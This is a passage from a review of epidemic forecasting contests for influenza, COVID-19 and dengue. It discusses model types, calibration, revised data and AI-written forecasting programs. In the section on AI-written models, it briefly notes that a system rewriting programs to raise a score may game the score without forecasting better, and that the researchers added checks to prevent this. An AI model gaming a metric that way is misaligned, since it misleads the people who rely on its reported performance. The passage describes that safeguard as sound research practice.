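The groups may also be too small to reveal any real differences that remain. FluSight usually had only three qualifying mechanistic models in each of the first two hospital seasons. If three mechanistic models compete with 12 others, their ranks must add up to ten or less (first, third and sixth, for example) for their lead to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A moderate advantage would often go undetected.

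Models of the same type could score very differently in those two seasons. In 2022–23, the team models with the best and worst relative WIS, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH and JHU_IDD-CovidSP, were both mechanistic. The season before, the best and worst were both labelled "statistical". Mathis and colleagues found every main type among both the stronger and the weaker models, and could not identify any features most often associated with high accuracy.

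They also labeled InfluPaint statistical, although it is a generative AI model. InfluPaint rose in the rankings without changing type, which suggests that a model's details matter more than its label. Its first FluSight version joined the generated weeks badly to the observed ones, and *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that this harmed its calibration.

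### Europe's COVID-19 forecasts

Sherratt, Grah and colleagues ran a better-adjusted test in *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on forecast accuracy*. They analyzed forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from 47 models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for many countries. They sorted the models into agent-based (simulating individual people), mechanistic, semi-mechanistic, statistical and other types.

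The raw scores differed between types of model, but teams had chosen different countries and entered at different times. A type that appeared mostly in calm periods would look accurate even if it had no advantage. Sherratt and colleagues therefore adjusted for country, date, horizon and whether the epidemic was growing or shrinking when they compared the scores of 181,851 forecasts made between March 2021 and March 2023. Unlike the dengue regression, their analysis also allowed for differences between individual models. After these adjustments, they found little systematic difference between the types.

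Models built for a single country did slightly better than those that covered several, but the evidence for this was weak, and much of the variation in accuracy remained unexplained. There were also still few independent models, so this analysis, too, could have missed a modest difference between types of model.

Researchers can also compare models on simulated outbreaks, which can cover a much wider range of epidemics than a few real seasons. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* tests 14 autoregressive, statistical and mechanistic models on outbreaks from Covasim, a program that simulates the spread of COVID-19 person by person. The models forecast hospital cases 7 and 14 days ahead. Some ranked well more often than others, but every model was the best on at least one forecast and the worst on at least one other. None of the 14 consistently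 beat the others, even though the outbreaks came from a transmission model, which might have favored the mechanistic models.

### Pretrained machine-learning models

Most evidence on machine learning in FluSight comes from models trained only on influenza data. Newer time-series "foundation models", like Chronos in Brazil's 2025 dengue contest, are first trained on data from many fields, such as road traffic and finance, in the hope that they learn patterns common to all those fields. They can then forecast an epidemic with little or no training on that disease. This could be especially useful early in an outbreak, when a team has too little data to train an ordinary machine-learning model.

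In *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues tested five of these models on diseases including influenza, dengue and chickenpox, and found good short-term accuracy. A fuller account, *Foundation time series models for forecasting and policy evaluation*, adds that the models reliably estimated peak timing months ahead and "possibly" did better than traditional models where data were limited. The tests used past epidemics, and case counts for many of these are public. Some of those counts may have been in the models' training data, which would make the forecasts look better than they were.

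*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 neural-network models on about 20 years of ILI data from ten US regions and about three seasons of hospital data. The models received only the data available on each forecast date. Pretraining helped most at three and four weeks ahead, and it helped more when the pretraining data were related to the target, such as influenza admissions for forecasting ILI. The best results came from the researchers' own system, which combines several pretrained models.

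Models built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, did worse than those designed for numbers. Jafari and colleagues suggest that converting counts into word-like units can obscure details that matter in an epidemic, such as how steeply cases are rising.

All 17 entries were neural networks, so the comparison can't show whether any would beat a good autoregression or a mechanistic model. It also scored only single-number forecasts, so it didn't test the models' probabilities. Real-time contests will provide a stronger test. ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, now lists Chronos-2 among the entries in its forecasting hub. The pretrained model forecasts there without further training on the hub's data.

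### Forecasting models written by AI

AI can also write the forecasting model, which may be mechanistic, statistical or a mixture. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes one system that does this, Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model writes a forecasting program, and ERA runs it on past data and scores it, for example by WIS. ERA then picks a program to rewrite, favoring those with good scores but also returning to ones it has explored less. The scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs. A human team could hardly try that many versions in a season.

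In a retrospective test on US COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25, ERA's average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for CDC's combined forecast. ERA chose a program for each forecast date based on the programs' performance over the previous six weeks.

Most or all of that advantage came from using revised data. The teams in the real contest worked with counts as hospitals first reported them, while ERA used the counts as of May 1, 2025, after most corrections. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the results by how much the latest count available to the teams later changed. In the table, a ratio below 1 means ERA did better than CDC's combined forecast.

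| Later change in the latest count | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS ÷ combined forecast's WIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA and the combined forecast were equally accurate when the latest count was barely revised. ERA's advantage was largest where the teams had worked with badly wrong numbers, and nine of the 1,430 state-weeks accounted for 20% of the total difference. In this table, ERA had an advantage of 5–8% where revisions were small, but when Bracher and Funk sorted revisions by number of admissions instead, its advantage was only 2% across all state-weeks with a revision of ten or fewer. They still consider it impressive that ERA matched the combined forecast.

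Aygün and colleagues also used ERA to mix different types of model, by giving it summaries of two existing methods and asking for a hybrid. The most successful hybrids tended to join different approaches, such as a model of disease spread with an autoregression, or machine learning with a seasonal average. Of 26 hybrids, 11 scored better than both of the methods they combined, but if a hybrid and its two source methods were equally good, the hybrid would come first by luck about a third of the time, or in about nine of 26 cases. The evidence is also limited because the comparison covered only three forecast dates.

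ERA's successor has since forecast well in real time, where it could not benefit from revised data. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) entered AI-written models for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) in the 2025–26 US season. Their entry combined several of these models and consistently matched or beat CDC's combined forecasts. Bracher and Funk report that it topped the leaderboards for all three diseases.

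This is the strongest result so far for AI in these contests, but it is weak evidence about which type of model is best. Martinson and colleagues describe the system's programs as methodologically diverse, and the entry benefited from both an extensive search and combining models. The search also needed safeguards, because a system that rewrites programs to raise a score may do so without forecasting better. The team found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this. A second automated check made sure that programs meant to follow a particular scientific theory did so.

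The real-time results cover one season, and Bracher and Funk caution that models' relative performance can change markedly over time. The approach still worked for RSV, where the system had little past data to learn from. This suggests that it could be useful for diseases that have attracted fewer modelling teams than influenza.

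## The view that overconfidence separates weak teams from strong ones

Models of the same type often score very differently, so something else must separate strong teams from weak ones. One possible explanation is that most teams work from the same counts and arrive at similar central forecasts, but weak teams overstate their certainty by making their intervals too narrow or putting too much probability on a few outcomes. If so, many weak teams could improve their scores a lot by widening their forecasts, without understanding the disease any better.

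### How forecasts become overconfident

A team's interval is too narrow when it leaves out a source of error, often uncertainty about the model's own settings. Suppose a state has 1,000 admissions this week and a team estimates that they are growing by 20% a week. If the team treats that rate as exact and allows only for random variation in the count, its 95% interval for four weeks ahead is about 1,985 to 2,163. But if growth could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30% a week, the count could be from about 1,460 to 2,860, a range nearly eight times as wide.

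More data can narrow the range of plausible settings for a model, but they don't help if the model's structure is wrong. A model that allows only one wave per season gives almost no probability to a second, higher peak like the one in 2024–25, however carefully the team estimates the model's settings.

Teams that turn simulations into probabilities also need to run enough of them. With 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that an outcome with a 1% probability never appears, and the team then gives it a probability of zero. With 1,000 runs, this almost never happens.

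The latest count is uncertain too, because hospitals may revise it. A team that treats it as exact starts with intervals that are too narrow. In its review of the 2024–25 influenza season, Delphi compared two otherwise identical models, one using the counts available at the time and the other using revised counts. The model with revised counts had better coverage.

Intervals based on past seasons can only reflect what happened in those seasons. Mathis and colleagues suggest that a lack of comparable past data may have contributed to the low coverage of FluSight's 95% intervals in the first two hospital seasons. The problem is worse if a team measures its errors on the same seasons it used to fit the model. This may explain why Team M did so much worse in the testing seasons of the dengue challenge than in the training seasons.

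Standard software makes some of these errors easier to avoid. Johansson and colleagues suggest that statistical models may have done slightly better in the dengue challenge because reliable uncertainty estimates are easier to get from standard packages than from custom-built mechanistic models. The seasonal baseline, which came from such a package, had the best overall calibration in the contest.

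### Common remedies

For binned forecasts, the simplest remedy is to give every bin a minimum probability. If a team with 11 bins keeps 90% of its own forecast and spreads the other 10% evenly, every bin has a probability of at least 0.009, so the worst possible logarithmic score is −4.70. A forecast that had put everything on the right bin would score only slightly worse, −0.10 instead of 0. The dengue challenge scored a zero probability on the right bin as −6.91. Under that rule, a team that always put all its probability on one bin would gain from this change if it was wrong more than about once in 24 forecasts.

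Areté's results show how much a minimum probability could matter. In the training seasons, it averaged −22.26 on Iquitos's peak week, the lowest early-season average of any team on any target, according to the supplement by Johansson and colleagues. The organisers replaced only exact zeros, so one or two forecasts with extremely small probabilities could have caused most of that low average. With a minimum of 0.001 in each bin, the average could not have fallen below −6.91. In the testing seasons, Areté averaged −3.36 on the same target.

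The usual remedy for overconfident interval forecasts is to set the width from past errors, preferably on data the team did not use to fit the model. This covers every source of error without the team having to list them. But it works only if there are enough past errors and future errors resemble them. Team D in the dengue challenge based its probabilities on past errors and still failed to beat the null model on any target in the first half of the testing seasons.

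Teams often have to use judgment in setting their intervals. One of Delphi's influenza models in 2024–25 extended the trend of the last four weeks in a straight line. To set its intervals, the team pooled past errors, made them symmetric and cut off the extremes at limits chosen by hand to give a reasonable width. Delphi found that the model was generally correct once the peak had begun but "catastrophically wrong" when it missed, and its average score was among the worst of the team's models.

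### Calibration and scores in the dengue challenge

The best evidence for the overconfidence view comes from the dengue challenge. The organisers grouped each team's forecasts by stated probability, such as 0.2 to 0.3, and measured the gap between the average probability in each group and the share of those outcomes that happened. They then compared this measure of calibration with the teams' logarithmic scores.

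| Target | Variation in scores explained by calibration, San Juan | Iquitos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak incidence | 79% | 91% |
| Peak week | 59% | 55% |
| Season total | 78% | 95% |

The link may be weaker for peak week because that target had 52 bins. Most forecasts gave most weeks a probability near zero, and most of those weeks were not the peak, so nearly every team looked well calibrated, even those with poor scores.

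Some of this link is built into the scoring, because a proper score already includes calibration. As Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021) explain in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, any proper score depends on how unpredictable the target is, how well the forecasts distinguish one situation from another (resolution), and how well calibrated they are.

Suppose a city has a severe season in half of all years. Early data let forecasters sort the years into two equal groups, one with an 80% chance of a severe season and the other with a 20% chance. The table shows the expected logarithmic scores of four forecasters.

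| Stated chance of a severe season | Unpredictability | Resolution | Miscalibration | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% every year | −0.69 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 80% or 20% | −0.69 | +0.19 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 95% or 5% | −0.69 | +0.19 | −0.14 | −0.64 |
| 99% or 1% | −0.69 | +0.19 | −0.43 | −0.93 |

The last three forecasters sort the years equally well and differ only in their stated confidence. The most confident of the three does worse than the forecaster who says 50% every year. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one year from another.

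The objection explains the link but not its strength. If the dengue teams had all been about equally well calibrated, differences in resolution, or how well they could tell seasons apart, would have explained most of the variation in their scores. The percentages were high, so the teams probably differed more in calibration than in resolution.

However, the organisers measured calibration and scores on the same few seasons, so bad luck could have lowered both. A team that is right to be 90% sure in each of four seasons still has a 34% chance of missing at least once, and it would then look overconfident. The calibration measure also reflects faults other than overconfidence, such as forecasts that are consistently too high.

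### How the weighted interval score splits into parts

The WIS makes it easier to see where a forecast lost points. Bracher and colleagues show how to split it into width, overprediction and underprediction. For an interval from *l* to *u* that leaves out a probability of α, and an outcome *y*, the parts are:

- Width: (α/2) × (u − l)
- Overprediction: l − y if the outcome is below the interval, otherwise zero
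- Underprediction: y − u if the outcome is above the interval, otherwise zero

Half the distance between the median and the outcome also counts as overprediction if the outcome is below the median, or as underprediction if it is above. The WIS is the sum of this amount and the parts for all *K* intervals, divided by *K* + ½.

In the earlier example of two teams whose medians both fell 50 admissions short, underprediction makes up 99% of the WIS for the team with the narrow interval and 86% for the team with the wide one. An overconfident team therefore tends to have a small width component and large penalties. But a bad median also causes large penalties, so this breakdown alone doesn't show whether a team's intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place.

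Published splits for individual teams are rare. Bracher and colleagues give them for two statistical FluSight models, which is too few to show how strong and weak teams differ in general. They also discuss a single mechanistic entry, FluOutlook_Mech, that fits the overconfidence view because its central forecasts were good but it gave too little probability to outcomes far from the center.

### Coverage and accuracy in FluSight

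The results that Mathis and colleagues published for FluSight's first two hospital seasons allow a rougher test on many more teams. They include each model's median error, which is the average distance between its median forecast and the outcome. If a team submitted its median for all 23 quantiles, its intervals would have no width and its WIS would equal its median error. Well-chosen intervals lower the WIS, to about 0.63 times the median error if outcomes follow a bell curve and the team judges its uncertainty correctly. A ratio near 1 means that the intervals barely improved on submitting the median alone.

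| Season and model | 95% coverage | Median error | WIS ÷ median error | Relative WIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **2021–22** | | | | |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 90% | 18.9 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Baseline | 83% | 24.1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 63% | 22.3 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| UT_FluCast-Voltaire | 91% | 35.2 | 0.67 | 1.39 |
| GH-Flusight | 13% | 31.9 | 0.97 | 1.81 |
| SigSci-CREG | 44% | 31.0 | 0.88 | 1.97 |
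| **2022–23** | | | | |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 78% | 58.0 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Baseline | 74% | 80.1 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | 80% | 175.0 | 0.74 | 1.88 |

GH-Flusight, from the consulting firm Guidehouse, is the clearest case of overconfidence. Its 95% intervals covered only 18% of outcomes one week ahead and 13% across all four horizons. If its intervals had lowered its WIS by the same proportion as the baseline's did, its relative WIS would have been about 1.3 instead of 1.81, so overconfidence probably explains more than half of its gap to the baseline. The rest came from its median forecasts, which had about a third more error than the baseline's.

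Overconfidence may also explain why MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH didn't beat the baseline in 2021–22. Its median forecasts were more accurate than the baseline's, but its WIS was slightly worse. The comparison isn't exact, because the team submitted only 91% of the possible forecasts.

Other results don't fit the view. UT_FluCast-Voltaire's 95% intervals covered 95% of outcomes one week ahead, but its relative WIS was 1.39 because its medians had 46% more error than the baseline's. In 2022–23, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH had the best relative WIS, although its 95% intervals covered only 81% of outcomes one week ahead. JHU_IDD-CovidSP had the worst relative WIS, although its coverage over all horizons was slightly better than MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH's.

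Delphi's review of 2024–25 has a similar example. One of its models forecast each week using data from the same time of year in past seasons, pooled across all states. Its 90% intervals covered 90% of outcomes, but its scores were among the worst of the team's models.

Teams' central forecasts also differed more in accuracy than the overconfidence view implies. Among the 21 qualifying team models in 2021–22, the largest median error was 2.1 times the smallest, while the highest ratio of WIS to median error was 1.5 times the lowest. Some of the difference in median errors may exist because teams skipped different forecasts.

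Across those 21 models, 95% coverage explains about half of the variation in relative WIS, but only about a tenth without the four models whose coverage was below 60%. In 2022–23, coverage explains about a tenth of the variation among the 16 team models, or about half without JHU_IDD-CovidSP. With so few models, one or two unusual ones can change the result. The 2021–22 figures suggest that severe overconfidence consistently leads to a poor score, while milder overconfidence may matter much less.

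Mild overconfidence was also too common to separate strong teams from weak ones. Mathis and colleagues judged almost every model overconfident, with the University of Massachusetts's UMass-trends_ensemble as the exception. In 2021–22, that model's 50% intervals covered 71% of outcomes, so they could have been narrower, but it still beat the baseline. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* later reported mild overconfidence in a strong model, InfluPaint. In a retrospective test, its 90% intervals covered 85% of outcomes in 2023–24, and it ranked fifth of 32.

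### Correcting teams' forecasts after the fact

Teams differ in many ways besides confidence, so comparisons between them can't isolate its effect. A better test is to correct the calibration of existing forecasts and see how much their scores improve.

Rumack and colleagues corrected the calibration of 27 FluSight models, using forecasts of influenza-like illness over nine seasons from 2010–11 to 2018–19. For each past forecast, they recorded the percentile of the forecast distribution where the outcome fell. These percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If too many are near the ends, the model is overconfident, and the correction moves probability from the middle of its forecasts to the tails.

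Suppose 40% of outcomes fall below a model's 10th percentile or above its 90th, when only 20% should. The correction doubles the probability in those tails and cuts the rest by a quarter. If the same pattern continues, the average logarithmic score rises by 0.4 × ln(2) + 0.6 × ln(0.75) = 0.10, so the model typically gives the outcome about 11% more probability. If 80% of outcomes fell in the tails, the score would rise by 0.83, and the model would typically give the outcome 2.3 times as much probability. Rumack and colleagues proved that the expected gain depends only on how unevenly outcomes are spread across the model's percentiles.

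Calibration can also change during a season. Some models predict too little change from week to week, so outcomes tend to be higher than forecast before the peak and lower afterwards. Rumack and colleagues therefore corrected each forecast using results from within three weeks of the same date in other seasons.

For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the correction improved the scores of almost all the models. It left all but two models almost perfectly calibrated, and those two had been worse than a null model. The gain in score closely matched the measured gain in calibration. For the teams' combined forecast, the correction helped about as much as making the forecast two days later would have. These results somewhat overstate what teams could have achieved at the time, because the correction for each season also used data from later seasons.

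The correction was less reliable for the start of the season and the timing and height of its peak, where it improved only about three-quarters of the models. Late in a season, forecasts of the peak are nearly certain and nearly always right. This can register as underconfidence, in which case the correction makes forecasts from before the peak too confident. Dengue teams would have faced a similar problem, with far fewer seasons to learn from.

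Correcting calibration made little difference to the WIS in a test on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, corrected forecasts from 15 teams for all 50 states, using only errors a team could have known at the time. Their method moves each quantile a little after every outcome. For example, it might raise the 95th percentile by 19 deaths whenever the outcome exceeds it and lower it by one death whenever it doesn't. These changes cancel out if the outcome exceeds the 95th percentile once in 20 weeks, as it should. A further step keeps the quantiles in order, so the 90th percentile never exceeds the 95th.

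After the correction, most teams were almost perfectly calibrated on average, but their WIS stayed about the same or improved slightly. Poor calibration therefore can't explain much of the difference in WIS between these 15 teams. Overconfidence may matter more in a whole contest, because Ding and colleagues included only teams with long, complete records and may have left out some of the most overconfident teams.

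The two tests covered different diseases and used different methods, but the scoring rule probably explains part of the difference between their results. The WIS penalizes a confident near miss much less than the logarithmic score can, so widening slightly narrow intervals improves the WIS only a little. Ding and colleagues' method also adjusts to a change in the epidemic only after the change appears in the outcomes, so its intervals could be too narrow when a wave begins and too wide after it passes, even if their average coverage is right.

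## The view that data decide accuracy

Overconfidence often comes from having too little past data, so the strong teams may have forecast better because they had more or better data. Contest organisers give every team the same counts, but teams can add older records, outside signals such as weather or internet searches, or their own corrections for late reports. If data decide accuracy, teams that do this should forecast better than the others.

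### Adding years of history

In autumn 2023, FluSight's hospital-admissions record contained only one influenza season with a normal pattern. The training data for Flusion, the University of Massachusetts model that led the 2023–24 season, therefore also included two older series (Ray, Wang and colleagues, *Flusion*, 2024). FluSurv-NET gives the rate of laboratory-confirmed influenza hospitalisations in the areas around selected hospitals. ILI+ multiplies the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) by the share of laboratory tests that find influenza. If 5% of visits are for ILI and 20% of tests are positive, ILI+ is 1%.

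The team left out the seasons around the 2009 influenza pandemic and the two seasons when influenza nearly vanished during the COVID-19 pandemic. It tried to correct the FluSurv-NET rates for cases that hospitals had missed. Using CDC's estimates of total hospitalisations, it multiplied the 2010–11 rates by 4.3 and the 2019–20 rates by 1.8.

The three series use different units, so the team put them on a common scale:

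1. It divided admissions by population to get a rate per 100,000 people.
2. It took the fourth root of every value in all three series. This turns a 16-fold rise into a doubling, so busy weeks don't swamp quiet ones.
3. It divided each value by the 95th percentile for that place and series, then subtracted the average.

Suppose a state has 10 admissions per 100,000 people in a week. The fourth root is 1.78, and if the state's 95th percentile is 2.0, dividing by it gives 0.89 before subtracting the average. A week with an ILI+ of 4% has a fourth root of 1.41, which also gives 0.89 if the 95th percentile for that series is 1.59. The model can then treat both weeks as similar points in an influenza season.

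Flusion's main model used gradient boosting and was trained on all places and all three series at once. Its 114 inputs included the week of the season, the time to or from Christmas, and the level and recent trend of the series. The older series supplied only past seasons, and Flusion did not use this week's ILI to forecast next week's admissions, so its results show the value of history and not of an extra current signal. The team averaged the main model's forecasts with those of a second boosted model, which had no inputs on the current level, and of an autoregression trained only on admissions.

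After the 2023–24 season, Ray and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system and forecast the season again. The table compares some of these versions with CDC's combined forecast.

| Version | Relative WIS | 95% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main boosted model, no corrections to the older series | 0.600 | 94% |
| Full Flusion | 0.622 | 96% |
| Main boosted model | 0.625 | 95% |
| Main boosted model, no fourth root | 0.642 | 95% |
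| CDC's combined forecast | 0.731 | 93% |
| Main boosted model, trained separately for each state | 0.780 | 89% |
| Autoregression, admissions only | 0.815 | 92% |
| Main boosted model, admissions only | 0.857 | 84% |

The main boosted model would have won the season on its own. Without the two older series, it had 37% more error and did worse than CDC's combined forecast. Training it separately for each state raised its error by 25%, and the other design choices mattered much less.

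The older series also made the model better calibrated. With admissions alone, its 95% intervals covered only 84% of outcomes, so a short record probably caused some of the overconfidence in the early hospital seasons.

The benefit of older data seems to depend on the method, and a team with a simple model may gain less. When both models were trained only on admissions, the autoregression beat the boosted model, presumably because it had far fewer parameters to estimate.

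The older data did not have to measure influenza precisely to be useful. Flusion's corrections for missed cases and for other illnesses made the main boosted model about 4% worse. The older data may have helped mainly by showing how influenza seasons usually rise and fall, which they can do without correction.

These tests cover a single, moderate season. The North Carolina test of a partly mechanistic model covered eight seasons and found a similar benefit. Training on earlier seasons improved that model's accuracy by 22%, while adding the two older series improved the accuracy of Flusion's boosted model by 27%.

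### Reconstructing the missing seasons

In *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate Influenza hospitalizations*, Meyer, Lu and colleagues at Northeastern University extended the record in a different way, by estimating hospital admissions in earlier seasons. They fitted a single straight-line relationship between ILI and influenza hospitalisations in nine states with long records of both, after transforming the data to reduce the effect of extreme values. They then applied it to past ILI data from every state except Florida, which had no ILI data. This gave them about ten extra seasons of estimated admissions.

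The estimates ended in June 2019 and the team's usable hospital data began in July 2021, so the team moved the estimated seasons forward by 104 weeks to make one continuous series. It had less than two weeks to prepare all this before the 2022–23 contest.

The team reports that it placed fourth that season and second in 2023–24. The two leading teams of 2023–24 had therefore both added older data, as one would expect if older data improve accuracy. But Meyer and colleagues also added gradient boosting to their system between the two seasons, so the better placing may have come from the method.

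Delphi copied Flusion's approach for 2024–25 and added the same two older series to its own models. Shemetov and Weber report that this improved the score. Restricting the training data to the same part of each past season also gave a large improvement, so the choice of training data matters as well as the amount.

Additional historical data help less when a season is unlike earlier ones. Delphi still predicted the downturn too early in 2024–25, which Shemetov and Weber call the worst season in 15 years. Flusion made a similar mistake in February 2024. Just before admissions in New York, Pennsylvania and Michigan rose to a second peak, it forecast that they would keep falling. CDC's combined forecast typically made the same mistake.

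Extra data on past dengue cases can't explain why teams differed so much in the 2015 dengue challenge. The rules barred teams from using other dengue data from the two cities or nearby places unless every team had access to them.

### Outside signals for influenza

An outside signal can help a forecast if it contains information about the current week that the official count doesn't yet include. Before the 2024–25 season, Delphi tested three such signals: emergency-department visits for influenza, Google searches for symptoms, and virus levels in wastewater. Shemetov and Weber report that emergency-department visits improved the model's score the most.

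The test probably favored the Google and wastewater data over the emergency-department data. Delphi delayed the emergency-department data by about a week to imitate real conditions, but it used the Google data with no delay, although those data had sometimes stopped arriving without warning. Delphi also suspected that the processing of the wastewater data used some information from later dates.

Emergency-department data may work well because the first figures are fairly reliable. According to CDC's page on its emergency-department forecasts, many facilities report automatically, which keeps the numbers reasonably stable. In a review of data revisions in 2024–25, Delphi found that in every state but Louisiana, the first published share of visits for influenza correlated more closely with final admissions than the first published admissions count did.

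The emergency-department record was too short to combine with Flusion's older series in one model, so Delphi built one model with the older data and another with emergency-department visits. Its final system combined both with a simpler forecast. When Delphi reran its models on the 2024–25 season, the emergency-department model's error was about 10% lower than that of the forecasts Delphi had submitted when measured per resident, but no lower when measured in total admissions. That is a modest benefit, and in the North Carolina test, too, emergency-department visits helped much less than earlier seasons did.

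Internet data also seem to help a little. *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends* reports that, in a test on past seasons, forecasts improved when researchers replaced or extended the latest hospitalisation rates with estimates. *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* reports limited benefits from using Wikipedia and Google data in ILI forecasts. Estimates of current activity probably helped more with the slow ILI figures than they would with today's faster hospital data.

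### Climate data in the dengue challenge

Ten of the 16 dengue teams used local climate data. Johansson and colleagues found that these teams' forecasts scored 0.14 points lower than the others, which means they gave the correct bin about 13% less probability. The published margin of error of 0.05 points is much too narrow, like the others from that regression. If each team counts once, the margin is probably more than a point, so we can't tell from the contest whether climate data helped or hurt.

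Climate data gave no clear advantage, even though dengue needs weather that suits mosquitoes. A model that uses the date and the usual seasonal pattern already has most of the information that climate data provide. Suppose a city's average temperature rises from 25°C in the coolest week of the year to 29°C in the warmest, and each extra degree raises weekly cases by 30%. Cases would then nearly triple (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9), but past case counts already show that rise every year.

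Temperature data add only the difference between this year and a normal one. If a week is usually within half a degree of its average, that difference changes cases by at most about 14%. In San Juan, the largest season in the training data had more than six times as many cases as a quiet one. In a city like this, temperature would explain why dengue rises every year but very little of the difference between seasons.

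Johansson and colleagues suggest that this may be why their seasonal baseline did well using past dengue counts alone. They add that future weather may matter more to a dengue forecast than past weather, and that weather forecasts have their own uncertainty. Each extra variable also means estimating more from a few seasons of data.

Climate data could still help in years with very unusual weather, as they may have done for the Barcelona model in Brazil, or in places with too few past cases to show the normal season.

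### Serotype and mosquito data

Serotype data might better distinguish one year from another, because past serotypes affect how many people can catch dengue. But only two teams used them, one to indicate that a serotype had recently arrived and the other in a complex transmission model of all four serotypes. The two models were too different to show how much the data helped, and Johansson and colleagues didn't try to estimate this.

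Even if more teams had used serotype data, they would have had few examples to learn from. Iquitos had only nine training seasons, and a city may go several years before a new serotype takes over.

Teams couldn't test the value of mosquito counts, because nobody had counts detailed enough to match the dengue data. All but one of the mechanistic models simulated the mosquitoes instead.

### How data revisions mislead a model

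A first report that is too low can make a growing epidemic appear to slow. Suppose admissions rise by 20% a week, from 1,000 to 1,200 to 1,440, but hospitals have so far reported only 85% of the latest week's admissions. The latest count is then 1,224, which is growth of only 2%. A model that projects that rate for three more weeks forecasts about 1,300 admissions, which is 48% below the roughly 2,490 that continued growth of 20% would produce. Models that average the trend over several weeks would make a smaller error.

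Revisions can also lower a figure. In the federal region that includes New York, the ILI figure for the third week of 2015 was revised from 6.2% to 5.6% and finally to 5.0%, according to *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*. A team therefore can't be sure that a season has peaked even when the published figures have started to fall. *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends* notes that ILI figures could change by up to 25% in either direction, and that revisions could continue for 40 weeks.

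Hospital admissions data have similar problems. Delphi's review of 2024–25 covered 1,336 weekly counts. Only 17% never changed, and 55% of the rest changed by less than 10%. Puerto Rico had the largest revisions, with an average gap of 36% between the highest and lowest published versions of the same count. Washington, Oklahoma and Arizona had average gaps of more than 25%. Arizona also twice cut its entire published record in half, then restored it.

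### How much accuracy revisions cost

The clearest measurement comes from two of Delphi's influenza models in 2024–25, which differed only in their data. The model that used final data had about 20% less error than the one that used the data available at the time. Final data helped most while hospital admissions were rising and around their peak, and made almost no difference once admissions were falling.

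Better handling of revisions probably could not have improved that model by much more than this, because no team can predict every correction. The result also may not apply generally, since Delphi found no clear difference when it ran the same comparison for COVID-19, even though those counts were revised by about as much.

Revisions explain less about why some teams beat others, because they affect everyone who uses the official counts. Ray and colleagues rescored the 2023–24 season after excluding state forecasts whose latest count was later revised by ten or more admissions, one-sixth of the total. In one excluded case, Washington's first count for a week was 43 and the final count was 4. Flusion still led, with a relative WIS of 0.58 against 0.72 for CDC's combined forecast. It made almost no allowance for revisions. The model was trained on past counts after most corrections had been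 made but had to forecast from first reports, a mismatch that Ray and colleagues acknowledge.

Teams can try to predict revisions before they forecast. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that first estimates a range of final values for the weeks already reported. It then simulates the rest of the season from values across that range, so the forecast includes uncertainty about the present as well as the future. The team's entry ranked first in FluSight in 2015–16, but it also combined several forecasting methods, so its success can't be attributed to this step.

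Correcting counts by hand worked badly for Delphi in 2024–25. The team replaced 23 influenza counts that looked wrong, and only eight of the replacements were closer to the final value than the originals. Five of the original counts turned out to be right. An automatic correction might do better, since Delphi found that many states underreport by a fairly consistent amount. The dengue challenge offers no evidence on this, because its organisers gave teams only final counts.

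### The 2024 pause in hospital reporting

The requirement for US hospitals to report influenza admissions lapsed at the end of April 2024 and returned six months later. Before the 2024–25 contest, Delphi built a fallback model that could forecast admissions from other signals alone, in case the hospital data did not arrive in time.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much the pause reduced forecast accuracy. The direct effect was probably small, because the pause fell mostly in months with little influenza, and Flusion's boosted models leave nearly all of those months out of their training data.

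Gaps during the season could do more harm. If hospitals with a fifth of a state's admissions fail to report, the published count falls by 20% even though no fewer people are ill. After reporting became mandatory again, first counts were still often too low. In Delphi's review of 2024–25, most of the 18 places with the largest revisions regularly had first counts below the final ones.

Contest scores may understate how much incomplete data harm forecasts. When Massachusetts sent incomplete data in December 2023, CDC announced that it would not score or publicise that week's forecasts for the state. This was fair to the teams, but it left out of the scores a week in which the state's health department had no dependable forecast.

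## The view that experience and tuning decide accuracy

Adding older data takes judgment. The Flusion team, for example, had to decide which seasons to leave out and how to put three different series on one scale. A team probably makes such decisions better after a few seasons of forecasting, when it may also have learned what to expect from late reports and how wide its intervals need to be. On this view, strong teams do well because they have practised and tune their models carefully.

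### Returning and first-time teams

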